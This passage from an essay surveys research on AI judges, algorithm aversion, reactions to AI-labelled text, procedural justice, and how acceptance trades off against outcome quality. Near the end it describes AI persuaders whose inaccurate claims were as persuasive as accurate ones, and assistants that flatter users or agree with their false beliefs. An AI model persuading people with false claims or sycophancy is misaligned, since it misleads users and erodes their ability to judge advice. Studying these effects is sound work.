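Model judges can also contradict themselves without pressure. In a preregistered experiment in 2026, four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, chose between a safer and a riskier bet and, in separate conversations, named a selling price for each. Like the students in the original experiments on preference reversal, they often chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Their choices and prices implied different rankings of the bets 48 per cent of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 31 per cent at the highest.

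Some of the conflict between a model's choices and its prices would occur by chance, because the same model can answer differently in different conversations. Suppose a model chooses the safer bet 80 per cent of the time but prices it higher only 35 per cent of the time. However its choices and prices are paired, at least 45 per cent of the pairs must conflict. The same calculation gives a minimum conflict of 34 per cent at the experiment's lowest settings and 27 per cent at its highest. The experiment used the kind of bets that produce reversals in people, so these aren't typical error rates for a model judge. The models may also have learned the pattern from published accounts of the human experiments. Still, developers should check whether a model judge's ratings and comparisons agree, just as they should for human annotators.

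Rewording the grading instructions also affects AI verdicts. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five models five versions of the same instructions, which human reviewers had judged equivalent. With identical wording, repeated verdicts agreed closely (Fleiss' kappa of 0.89). Across the different wordings, kappa fell to 0.24 according to the paper's text, or 0.40 according to its table of averages. Ten human annotators who worked from the same versions had a kappa of 0.80, although they had been selected for their good track records. The models' verdicts were more consistent when they checked an answer against a source or a known solution than when they rated how interesting or helpful it was. Combining verdicts from several wordings made them more stable.

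A judge can also be consistent but unreliable. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested two small models that each scored 300 answers three times. One gave the same score all three times for 97 per cent of answers and the other for 92 per cent, yet their scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.28 and 0.34. Both models were far weaker than current ones, so the low correlations provide little evidence about the best judges available today.

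### Where people disagree

Model judges seem to match human ratings least well where people disagree. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They compared the average ratings with scores from reward models, model judges and other language models. The correlations were lower for answers on which people disagreed, and for answers of similar average quality.

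Even a perfect judge would show part of this drop. Suppose individual ratings scatter around an answer's true average with a standard deviation of 1, so that the mean of 25 ratings has a standard error of 0.2. If the true averages of different answers have a standard deviation of 0.6, a judge that knew every true average would correlate with the measured ones at about 0.95. If the researchers keep only answers of similar quality, whose true averages have a standard deviation of 0.2, the same judge would reach only about 0.71, because the error in the mean ratings is now as large as the spread in true averages.

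A more basic problem is that average ratings hide disagreement. If half of the raters give an answer 5 and half give it 1, it has the same average as an answer that everyone gives 3. A judge that predicts 3 for both is accurate about the average but doesn't show that raters disagree about the first answer, which is what a developer would most want to know.

### Does a validated judge escape human errors?

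Developers usually check that a model judge agrees with people before relying on it. This check favours judges that make the same errors as people. In the scan-labelling example, the system that copied the doctors would pass with 95 per cent agreement, while the system that was always right might fail with 80 per cent. If the developer then used the copy to grade other systems, it would repeat most of the doctors' mistakes, and its verdicts would look more objective because no doctor was involved.

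An AI judge trained on human labels may be more accurate than any single rater if the raters' errors are random, because it can learn the general pattern without the errors. If the raters share an error, the judge can learn it as part of the pattern. Comparing the judge with more human labels can't reveal a shared error, but testing it on cases where the right answer is known from another source can.

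Using several judges helps only if their errors differ. Suppose three judges are each right 80 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, a unanimous verdict is right about 98 per cent of the time. If they all make the same errors, they are always unanimous and still right only 80 per cent of the time. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises this concern about using AI systems to research the safety of other AI systems, where treating related results as independent could make people too confident that a system is safe.

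### Matching the standard to the task

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, see such problems as limits on human supervision. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list five bottlenecks: biased, context-dependent judgement, disputed values, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about what would otherwise have happened, and limited expertise for checking answers. They want to strengthen human judgement so that it stays reliable as AI systems do more and exceed people's expertise. Which bottleneck matters most depends on the task.

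If an answer can be checked, the score should come from the check. A program can run code, and a specialist can look up whether a drug causes a cough. The main obstacles are limited expertise and attention, so it is better to check a small sample thoroughly than to collect many quick opinions. Developers should include a random sample of cases where the system and the labels agree, because checking only the disagreements saves effort but misses the errors they share. For the system that copied the doctors, a developer who checked only the 50 scans on which they disagreed would find 40 errors and conclude that the system was 96 per cent accurate. Its real accuracy was 77 per cent, because it made another 190 errors on scans where it agreed with the doctors.

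When the outcome comes later, people have to guess what would have happened under a different decision. Voudouris and colleagues count this among the bottlenecks. A randomised trial such as MASAI avoids the guess by testing both procedures on similar groups. Where randomisation isn't possible, differences between decision-makers may partly substitute for it, as they did for bail. In both cases, evaluators should decide in advance which outcomes count, including harms to particular groups, and shouldn't treat an early sign such as the number of cancers detected as the final result.

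For matters of taste or value, people's answers are the evidence, so it is important to choose the right people to ask. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) distinguishes tasks such as counting the words in a document, where disagreement is an error to correct, from tasks such as identifying sexist language, where disagreement partly reflects people's different experiences and beliefs. Kraus and Kroll warn against forcing agreement on the second kind of task. In one project, researchers wrote such strict rules for classifying violence on television that raters consistently put a show of funny home videos in the same category as a crime drama, a result few viewers would have agreed with. Kraus and Kroll recommend asking people who represent the system's users and preserving the variation in their answers.

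Many tasks combine all of these. For a diet plan for someone with kidney disease, a program can add up the potassium and compare the total with a guideline. A trial could measure whether the plan slows the disease, but this would take months or years. The patient is the one to judge whether the food suits her tastes. In the Med-Diet study, clinical experts answered versions of the potassium and taste questions on the same five-point scale. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that splitting up a hard judgement in this way helps only if each part is easier to judge than the whole. The potassium clearly is, but it is less clear that deciding how much enjoyment a patient should give up for a small improvement in her kidneys is any easier.

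## Experiments on how people receive decisions by AI

A radiologist can ignore an accurate AI warning, and a patient can refuse to act on it. To find out why people accept or reject what an AI system produces, researchers keep the decision or text the same, so that differences in people's reactions can't be due to the content. They vary who people think made it, what people know about the AI's past errors, or how much say people have.

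### Giving up on a model after seeing it err

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict real business students' percentile rank among their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same application data. The first study had 361 participants. Some saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, some saw their own forecasts with the results, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to have their bonus in a final round determined by the model's forecasts or their own.

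People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it, although its average error was about 23 percentiles and theirs was about 27. Seeing their own errors did not make them significantly less likely to bet on themselves. The results were similar when people chose between the model and another participant, and when they ranked American states by airline traffic, where the model's average error was about half of theirs. The researchers called this reluctance "algorithm aversion".

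Of the 90 people in the first study who saw both the model's forecasts and their own, 61 saw the model do better over the 15 cases. Even these 61 were less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen its forecasts. On average, the model's forecasts would have earned a participant $1.78, and their own would have earned $1.38. Choosing themselves was a mistake for people who wanted the larger bonus and had just watched the model beat them. Still, it is reasonable to lose some confidence in a model described as sophisticated after watching it miss by 23 percentiles, and the other participants, whom chance had favoured, had some reason to trust themselves.

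### A small power to adjust

In a later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), the same researchers told people that a model for predicting school test results was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to use its forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32 per cent chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76 per cent chose it.

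An online experiment with 816 people varied how much they could adjust the model's estimates. When they could not adjust them at all, 47 per cent chose the model. When they could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71, 71 and 68 per cent chose it. A change of two percentiles can do little to correct a model that misses by 17.5, so most people probably did not choose it because they could make it more accurate. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) lists a desire for agency among the causes of aversion, which fits this result.

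Wanting some control is not an error in itself, and here it could do little harm to accuracy, because someone who can move each forecast by at most two percentiles can add at most two percentiles to the model's average error. People who could adjust the forecasts made smaller errors overall than those who could not, because more of them used the model. According to an earlier draft of the paper, being able to adjust the forecasts also stopped people from losing confidence in the model after it made mistakes.

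### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and then made a second estimate. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (second estimate - first estimate)/(advice - first estimate)

Someone who first guesses that a man weighs 143 pounds, is advised that he weighs 163 and changes the guess to 153 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Everyone in an experiment received the same advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people:

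| What people estimated | Weight on "algorithm" advice | Weight on "human" advice |
|---|---|---|
| A person's weight, from a photograph | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| The chart position of songs | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How much one stranger would like another | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Both labels were true, because the advice was an average of earlier participants' estimates, and averaging is a simple algorithm. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the last result in the table, and the researchers wrongly expected people to give more weight to human advice.

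People can prefer an algorithm and still use it too little. In another experiment, the human advice came from one randomly chosen person, while the algorithm's advice was based on the estimates of 314 people. If everyone is equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best weight to give the average of n other people's estimates is n/(n + 1), which is 0.5 for one person and 0.997 for 314. Participants gave the human advice a weight of about 0.24 and the algorithm's advice 0.34, which was further below the best weight.

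Professional experience did not help people use advice from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues gave forecasting questions to 70 American national security professionals and 301 members of the public. The professionals gave little weight to advice, whether it came from an algorithm or from other people, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when it came from an algorithm. This comparison rests on only three forecasts, and on one of them the advice was badly wrong. The advice was that sanctions over a cyber attack had a 12 per cent chance of happening, and they did happen. Distrusting such advice is sensible for someone who knows something it leaves out, but the professionals' forecasts showed no evidence of such knowledge.

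### Why the experiments disagree

The two groups of researchers mostly asked different questions. Logg and colleagues point out that before Dietvorst's participants saw any forecasts, they either preferred the model or had no preference. To check, they repeated the airline task without showing anyone the model's record, and varied the human alternative:

| Alternative to the algorithm | What people knew about its errors | Could they adjust it? | Share choosing the algorithm |
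|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's estimate | Nothing | No | 88% |
| Their own estimate | Nothing | No | 66% |
| Their own estimates (laboratory) | Average size | No | 32% |
| Their own estimates (online) | Average size | No | 47% |
| Their own estimates (online) | Average size | By up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

The first two rows come from one experiment with random assignment, so the gap between them shows that people favour their own judgement over a stranger's. The other rows come from the test-score experiments and may differ from the first two partly because the task was different. Together with the 2015 studies, though, they suggest that people start out fairly willing to use an algorithm and become less willing when they learn about its errors or have to give up their own judgement.

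The kind of decision also affects whether people prefer AI. In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people prefer AI when they think that it is more capable than a human and that the decision does not need to be tailored to the individual, and that they prefer humans otherwise.

They measured preferences with Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The average preference was for AI where both conditions held (d = 0.27) and for humans in other cases (d = 0.50). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen score for AI is higher than a randomly chosen score for a human about 58 per cent of the time in the first case, and lower about 64 per cent of the time in the second.

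The supplement to the meta-analysis gives separate figures for each combination after removing eight extreme results. Positive numbers favour AI, and the last column shows where 80 per cent of new studies should fall:

| AI seems more capable | Decision seems to need tailoring | Average d | Range for new studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.27 | -0.14 to 0.67 |
| Yes | Yes | -0.43 | -0.67 to -0.19 |
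| No | Yes | -0.36 | -0.87 to 0.15 |
| No | No | -0.47 | -1.12 to 0.17 |

Unsurprisingly, people prefer whichever decision-maker they think is more capable. The difference between the top two rows is more informative, because it suggests that people may reject an AI system they consider superior if they want someone to look at their particular case. The framework still leaves much unexplained, since the range in the top row suggests that about one new study in five would find a preference for humans even where both conditions favour AI.

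MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), a press release about the research, gives the example of patients who prefer a human doctor even when AI is better at identifying skin cancer from images. Whether this preference is a mistake depends on the task. A patient's personal circumstances may add little to reading an image, but they matter a great deal in deciding whether a frail patient should have surgery. A patient who rejects AI for both tasks may be applying a sensible concern about personal circumstances too widely.

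Results were also more favourable to AI when researchers measured attitudes instead of behaviour, when different people judged the AI and the human, when the AI was a physical robot, and in countries with low unemployment. Aversion was stronger in countries with more education and internet use. The studies compared differ in many other ways, so these patterns can't show that education, for example, makes people averse to AI. People who compare an AI and a human directly don't always prefer the human. When Logg and colleagues offered people a choice of adviser, 39 of 52 chose the algorithm.

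Qin and colleagues' list includes no articles published after 2022, so their results provide little evidence about people who use chatbots every day. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analysed 440 results from two decades of consumer research and found a smaller average preference against AI (d = 0.21). They describe resistance to AI as changing rapidly and often resulting from how researchers study it.

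### The same words under another label

Forecasts can eventually be checked against a right answer, but a comforting message is largely meant to affect its reader, and its effect depends partly on who the reader thinks wrote it. In *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), people received replies written by AI or by another person. USC (2024) reports that the AI replies made people feel more heard than replies from untrained people did, but that people felt less heard when they learned that a message came from AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes what appears to be the same study and adds that AI and human replies did equally well when both were accurately labelled.

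*Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. AI wrote the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. Participants rated replies labelled as human as more empathic and supportive. They rated even these replies lower if they suspected that AI had helped to write them. ScienceBlog reports that participants were willing to wait days or even weeks for a human reply rather than get an AI reply immediately.

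These reactions may be reasonable even though the words were the same, because a reply from a person also shows that somebody spent time reading about the recipient's troubles. Rubin and colleagues found that ratings dropped mainly for replies that expressed shared feeling and care. This fits the idea that people were responding to a real difference between the replies, because "I feel for you" is true only if the writer feels something. A general dislike of machines should have lowered ratings of practical replies just as much.

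The design also involves deception, because to keep the text the same, the researchers had to tell some people that a human had written an AI reply. Those people rated the reply higher partly because they believed someone had given them attention, a false belief that an accurate label would have corrected. Their higher ratings therefore don't show how good the reply was for them.

A change in judgements of fact is harder to defend. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* describes an experiment in which readers rated AI therapy transcripts above human ones, then reversed that ranking after learning who had written which. The ranking reversed not only for empathy and professionalism but also for factual correctness, which does not depend on the author. A reader who can't check a claim may reasonably use its source as a clue, though this can mislead when the source is less accurate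 than it seems.

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. People rated headlines labeled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether AI or a person had written them. Altay and Gilardi attribute this to an assumption that AI had done everything without human help. If so, readers were reacting to the possibility that nobody had checked the headlines, which is a fair concern, but the label didn't show whether anyone had. Researchers could test this explanation by adding that an editor had verified the headline. If the label's effect then disappeared, accountability would explain it better than dislike of AI would.

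Lower ratings do not necessarily mean less influence. In research covered by PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages*, messages about public policy shifted readers' views by almost 10 percentage points on average, and they still persuaded readers when labelled as AI-generated. Ratings and choices can also conflict, as in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. Someone may think an AI reply is better written and still want to hear from a friend. The paper notes that most earlier experiments assigned people a source of empathy, whereas outside the laboratory people choose one.

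As people become more familiar with AI, AI labels could affect their ratings less, or people could become quicker to suspect AI and so give lower ratings to messages that humans wrote. Repeating an experiment every year with the same messages would help to separate changes in attitude from improvements in AI writing.

### A chance to speak

People also care about how a decision is made. Psychologists call the perceived fairness of the process procedural justice, to distinguish it from the fairness of the result. In 1990 Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested whether people value having a say even when it can't change anything. An experimenter set students a goal for a task. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter decided, some only afterwards, when it was too late to change the goal, and some not at all.

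Students who spoke before the decision thought the procedure was fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it was fairer than those who had no say did. The students' sense of control explained only part of the effect of speaking. People who adjust a forecast by two percentiles may value the opportunity for a similar reason.

People can reasonably value a chance to speak, because being heard can be a sign of respect and an authority that listens today may decide differently next time. They are mistaken if they conclude that their opinion affected a decision that was already final. An organisation could exploit this by adding a comment box that nobody reads. As with flattery, a system trained to make people feel fairly treated could learn to offer such a box without making its decisions any fairer.

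In 2018 Sonja Ötting and Günter Maier asked people to imagine a human, a robot or a computer system making decisions at work. People reacted better to all three when the procedure was fair. In the same year, Min Kyung Lee found that people considered algorithms about as fair as human managers for scheduling and assigning work, but less fair for hiring and evaluating staff. In experiments that David Newman, Nathanael Fast and Derek Harmon published in 2020, people thought that algorithms ignored qualities that are hard to put into numbers, which may explain Lee's finding about hiring and evaluation.

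That objection is partly about facts. If a hiring system uses only test scores and dates of employment, an applicant is right that it doesn't take into account how she handled a difficult colleague. If a human manager would have used only the same information, her complaint applies equally to him. To address this, the employer could tell applicants what information each decision-maker uses and let them add what is missing.

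Some human and AI decisions also differ in whether they can be appealed. An applicant may prefer a manager because she can ask him to reconsider, but an experiment that mentions only "a manager" or "an algorithm" leaves her to guess whether either would. Researchers could separate the effect of appeal from that of the decision-maker by varying the two independently. If people rated an algorithm with a human appeal as highly as a manager with the same appeal, their objection would be to having no recourse. None of the three workplace studies includes the most informative condition from 1990, in which people speak to a decision-maker who has already decided. The studies therefore can't show whether people value being heard by a machine when speaking can't change the result.

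### What imagined decisions leave out

Many of these experiments use vignettes, short descriptions of situations that participants imagine being in. They let researchers change one detail at a time and study decisions that would be unethical to stage, such as a refusal of medical treatment. But a participant who says she would reject an AI doctor doesn't have to wait three weeks for a human one, pay more, or live with a worse diagnosis. She also can't learn from months of use whether the system is better or worse than she expected.

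Dietvorst's and Logg's experiments avoid some of these problems because participants could earn money for accurate answers. However, the amounts were small, and participants chose whether to use an algorithm, which a loan applicant rejected by one cannot do. Widespread use of chatbots is likewise poor evidence that people would accept an AI decision about their own benefits or prison sentence.

In a field experiment that Bing Bai and colleagues published in 2022, half of the workers at an Alibaba warehouse got their lists of items to collect from a machine and the other half got them from a person. The same rule determined the lists in both cases. Workers who got their lists from the machine considered the process fairer, and they collected items about 16 to 18 per cent faster. They may have suspected a person of giving the easy lists to friends. That suspicion would have been wrong here,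 but workers who have had supervisors with favourites have good reason to prefer a machine.

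## Choosing between the better outcome and the accepted one

The Alibaba warehouse lost nothing by giving workers the machine they preferred, because the lists were the same either way. Often, though, people prefer an option that is worse by a checkable standard. A hospital may have to choose between a more effective treatment and one that more patients will take.

In 1963 the psychologist Norman Maier proposed judging decisions on two separate dimensions, objective quality and acceptance. In *Assets and Liabilities in Group Problem Solving*, Maier (1967) explains that many solutions work only if other people support them, so a worse solution that people accept can achieve more than a better one they resist. He also warns that groups often confuse reaching agreement with finding the right answer. In one line of research, he and a colleague scored each proposal by subtracting critical comments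 from supportive ones. The first proposal to reach +15 became the group's choice about 85 per cent of the time, whatever its quality.

Vroom and Yetton, in *Leadership and Decision-Making*, turned such considerations into a decision tree for choosing how far managers should involve their staff. Its questions, listed in Saylor Academy's course text *Leadership and Decision-Making*, include whether the quality of the solution matters, whether the manager has enough information, and whether the decision will fail unless staff accept it. A manager can decide alone when buying a server that only she will use, but if she is redesigning the night shift, she needs people to work it, and they may know things about it that she doesn't. Pate and Heiman (1987), in *A Test of the Vroom‐Yetton Decision Model in Seven Field Settings*, point out that the model will give bad advice if its assumptions about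 the effects of leaders' behaviour are wrong.

### Multiplying quality by uptake

Suppose treatment A cures 90 per cent of the people who take it, but only half of patients will take it. Treatment B cures 70 per cent, and 80 per cent of patients will take it. If nobody recovers without treatment, the share of all patients cured is the uptake multiplied by the cure rate:

A: 0.5 × 0.9 = 45%

B: 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%

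B cures more people, although A is better for anyone willing to take either. A overtakes B once its uptake passes 0.56/0.9, or about 62 per cent. If a share s of patients would recover without treatment, the threshold becomes

0.8 × (0.7 - s)/(0.9 - s)

With s = 0.3, A needs an uptake of only about 53 per cent.

A hospital that offers A also has alternatives to replacing it with B. The last row of this table assumes that everyone who would take A would also take B:

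| What the hospital does | Patients treated, per 100 | Patients cured, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Offers only A | 50 | 45 |
| Offers only B | 80 | 56 |
| Offers only A and raises its uptake to 65% | 65 | 58.5 |
| Offers A, then B to those who refuse | 50 with A, 30 with B | 66 |

Raising uptake can be hard. SUPPORT Summaries (2016) reports that only 34 of 81 attempts to help people keep to long-term treatments improved adherence. Experience with bowel cancer screening suggests that uptake may be easier to raise when the obstacle is practical.

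A colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, finds cancers more reliably than a stool test but requires more of the patient. In *Effect of invitation to colonoscopy versus faecal immunochemical test screening*, Castells, Quintero and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 57,404 people in Spain to be invited for either one colonoscopy or a stool test every two years. In the stool-test group, 39.9 per cent had some form of screening, compared with 31.8 per cent in the colonoscopy group. Over ten years, bowel cancer killed 0.24 per cent of the stool-test group and 0.22 per cent of the colonoscopy group. The stool test met the trial's standard for being not much worse, but that standard was lenient because it allowed a difference of up to 0.16 percentage points, which is large next to a risk of 0.22 per cent.

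The trial doesn't show how much uptake mattered, so we can't conclude that higher uptake made up for a weaker test. *Colonoscopy versus biennial FIT screening* (2026), a reanalysis of data from the 17,270 people who started screening, found similar rates of bowel cancer with both tests, and its estimates of deaths were too imprecise to show which test prevented more.

A trial in Norway, Poland and Sweden shows more clearly how low uptake limits the benefit of screening. According to *Colonoscopy lowers CRC incidence but not mortality* (Becker's ASC, 2026), colonoscopy reduced the risk of bowel cancer by 45 per cent among people who had one, but by only 19 per cent among everyone invited. Those figures fit an uptake of about 42 per cent, since 0.42 × 0.45 ≈ 0.19.

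Uptake depends heavily on how a service makes the offer. Brenner and Hoffmeister (2026), in *Effective Colorectal Cancer Screening*, report that 60.7 per cent of people accepted a colonoscopy in Norway but only 22.9 per cent in the Netherlands. National programmes that post stool tests to people's homes achieve uptake well above 60 per cent, whereas people in the Spanish trial had to make an appointment at a local office. A combined offer may do better still. Heisser, Cardoso and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing colonoscopy‐based colorectal cancer screening by low‐barrier, low‐threshold pretesting*, simulated a colonoscopy invitation that included the option of a very sensitive stool test. Depending on the test's sensitivity, the combined offer prevented 16 to 72 per cent more cancers than conventional colonoscopy screening.

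Multiplying uptake by effectiveness also assumes that reluctant people would benefit as much as willing ones. Blanks, Alison and Reeves (2025), in *Invitation for FOBt screening and colorectal cancer mortality*, found that British women who declined screening had about twice the risk of dying from bowel cancer, but also about twice the risk of dying from any cause. They were poorer and smoked more, so their attitude to screening was far from the only difference between them and those who accepted.

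### Why acceptance might matter, and when it shouldn't

The uptake calculation counts acceptance only because it affects results, and it leaves out why people refuse. Suppose some patients won't see doctors from an ethnic minority. A clinic that keeps those doctors away from patients might raise uptake and cure more people, but it would be giving in to prejudice and harming its own staff. The calculation also leaves out people who aren't patients, such as those an unvaccinated person infects. A hospital could add these harms to the total, but many people would think the clinic was acting wrongly even if its policy still did more good overall.

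Objections can also contain information that the standard leaves out. A delivery driver may refuse treatment A because it makes her drowsy, which the cure rate doesn't measure. Maier found that leaders who saw dissenters as people with ideas got more innovative solutions, and more acceptance, than leaders who saw them as troublemakers. But some objections contain nothing new. People abandoned a forecasting model after seeing its errors, even when they had seen it forecast better than they did. To find out whether an objection is informative, the hospital could remove its supposed cause. If the driver accepts A once she can take it at bedtime, drowsiness was probably the problem, and her acceptance is better evidence of that than her stated reason alone.

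Acceptance may matter even when it doesn't change the outcome or reveal any new facts. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to infer that whoever knows best what to do has a right to command. He writes, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" It makes sense to defer to a doctor, but her right to treat a patient comes mainly from the patient's consent.

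Most people never consented to their government, so Estlund instead requires that a justification for political power be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. A view can qualify even if it is mistaken, so an atheist can object to a law that rests only on Catholic doctrine, even if the doctrine is true. Someone who believes his race should rule others can't object on that basis, because his view doesn't qualify. Estlund also thinks the quality of decisions matters, so a coin toss wouldn't justify a law even though it would be fair. He compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because trials tend to reach the right answer.

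The economist Bryan Caplan objected that majorities also boss people around. In Cato Unbound's *The Bossy Majority* (2006), he argued that economists who block a popular tariff are mostly protecting consumers from the majority. In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), he added that "because I know best" is a better reason than "because there are more of us". In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund agreed that majorities boss people around and said that his question about bosses sometimes has a good answer. Caplan's point decisively refutes the view that a majority's approval is sufficient. It is a weaker objection to Estlund's test, which requires a justification to be acceptable to the losing side as well.

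A harder problem for Estlund is deciding which views qualify. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, notes that critics doubt there is a principled way to do this. Without one, a designer could dismiss any inconvenient objection as prejudice. Viehoff's own argument against rule by experts avoids the issue. He argues that obeying an expert makes up for a person's poor judgement only if she can identify the right expert, and what the expert requires of her, more reliably than she can judge the question herself. A patient who can't read a scan may be able to check how often an AI system's past readings were right, but she has no such record to check on whether a longer life is worth more pain, because no later result settles that question.

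### Manufactured acceptance

If acceptance improves results, institutions have a reason to produce it even when they haven't earned it. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested whether an explanation has to contain any information to raise trust. Thirty people used an app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, and ten saw nearly empty ones, such as that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten read how her age, weight and height affected the plan.

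People who saw empty explanations reported about as much trust as those who saw real ones, and more than those who saw none. Four people in each group with explanations chose the salad, and nobody in the group without explanations did. The groups were so small that chance alone would produce a gap of four to none about 9 per cent of the time. The "empty" explanation of the recommended meal also included the claim that the meal would give the best result, which gives anyone who believes it a reason to choose that meal. The researchers had scripted the app's recommendations, so even the "real" explanations described a calculation that never took place.

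Other studies suggest limits to this effect. In a master's thesis, Papenmeier found that nonsensical explanations could reduce trust and that good explanations did not make people trust a bad classifier. But explanations can mislead people about a system they have used themselves. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found in an experiment, reported in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them.

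A conversation can influence people much more than a line of text in an app. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first released in June, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a British policy in writing with either an AI system or a human, without telling them which. The AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did. In a separate experiment, one of the AI systems persuaded people to give 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional fundraisers did.

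The advantage seems to come from the amount of information. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to the length and speed of human messages, the systems made about 12 and did no better than debaters given extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. People could hardly tell the difference, since their suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims (correlation 0.05).

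The participants were paid and were talking to strangers. Among those the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Persuasion that fades is little use for getting someone to take a tablet every day for years, but it can be enough to change how someone votes or whether they agree to an irreversible operation.

To tell earned acceptance from induced acceptance, a developer could check whether the same method would work as well for a worse option. The test would give some people sound advice and others flawed advice, with and without an explanation. Suppose that without an explanation, half of people accept the advice, whether it is sound or flawed. If explanations raise acceptance of sound advice to 80 per cent and lower acceptance of flawed advice to 30 per cent, they are helping people judge. If acceptance of both rises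 to 80 per cent, the explanations are making people more likely to agree without helping them tell sound advice from flawed. The AI persuaders would probably do badly on this test.

That criterion can't settle every case. Posting stool tests to people's homes would probably raise the uptake of a useless test too, yet it isn't manipulative, because it saves people a trip without changing what they believe. A second question is whether the method would still work if people knew about it. A health service can openly say that it posts tests for convenience, but a developer who admitted that an explanation was empty would probably lose the trust the explanation had won. A conversation with dozens of true claims, too many to weigh in fifteen minutes, is harder to classify, because someone may come away better informed and still have agreed before thinking the matter through.

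### Medical advice, scarce kidneys and an assistant's manner

A competent adult can refuse treatment, so her acceptance decides what happens to her, but it doesn't affect how well the treatment works. An AI adviser should give her accurate figures for A and B, and it can adapt its tone and suggest ways to work around a side effect. The patient with the cough needed the facts in answer B and the kindness of answer A. Training models to be warmer has made them less accurate, so a developer would have to check that the warmer answer still got the facts right.

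Offering both treatments avoids most of the conflict for an individual patient, but a health service that can afford only one will find it harder to avoid. If it replaces A with B, the 50 patients in every 100 who would have taken A lose 10 cures between them, while 30 others gain 21. Someone who cares most about the total number of cures will favour B, but someone else may think it unfair that patients who would have accepted the more effective treatment do worse because others refuse it.

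When a hospital has one kidney and two suitable patients, uptake hardly matters, because either patient would probably accept the kidney. The patient who loses can't opt out of the decision, so the argument from legitimacy is much stronger here. It supports seeking acceptance for the allocation rule before anyone knows who will lose under it, including from people who might, rather than voting on each patient, which would let prejudice or a moving story decide.

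Acceptance of the rule can still affect results if it changes how many people donate. Suppose one rule gains 10 years of life per kidney and attracts 1,000 donations, while a more trusted rule gains 9 years per kidney and attracts 1,200. The trusted rule gains 10,800 years in total, compared with 10,000 for the other. But a popular rule may be unjust. The public might want people with past violent crimes to wait longer for a kidney, a preference that the kidney study's list of features allowed. Some would call that a defensible view about who deserves help, others an extra punishment that no court imposed. People also disagree about how many years of life to give up so that older patients have a fair chance.

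A personal assistant's manner should be judged almost entirely by whether the user approves of it. Whether a user wants short answers or jokes is a matter of taste, she can change her mind later, and her choice affects nobody else. Her approval is no longer enough when the style changes the content, as when an assistant agrees with a false belief to seem friendly, or when the style affects other people. For example, if the assistant's flattery persuades her not to apologise to a friend after a quarrel, the friend is affected but had no say in how the assistant behaves.

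A developer could let Maya choose the tone but not whether the assistant corrects her mistakes. The right choice is less clear if she knows the assistant is flattering her, enjoys it and asks for more. People who put her right to choose first would allow the flattery, perhaps with an occasional reminder. Others would refuse because she may not notice it changing how she treats her friends.
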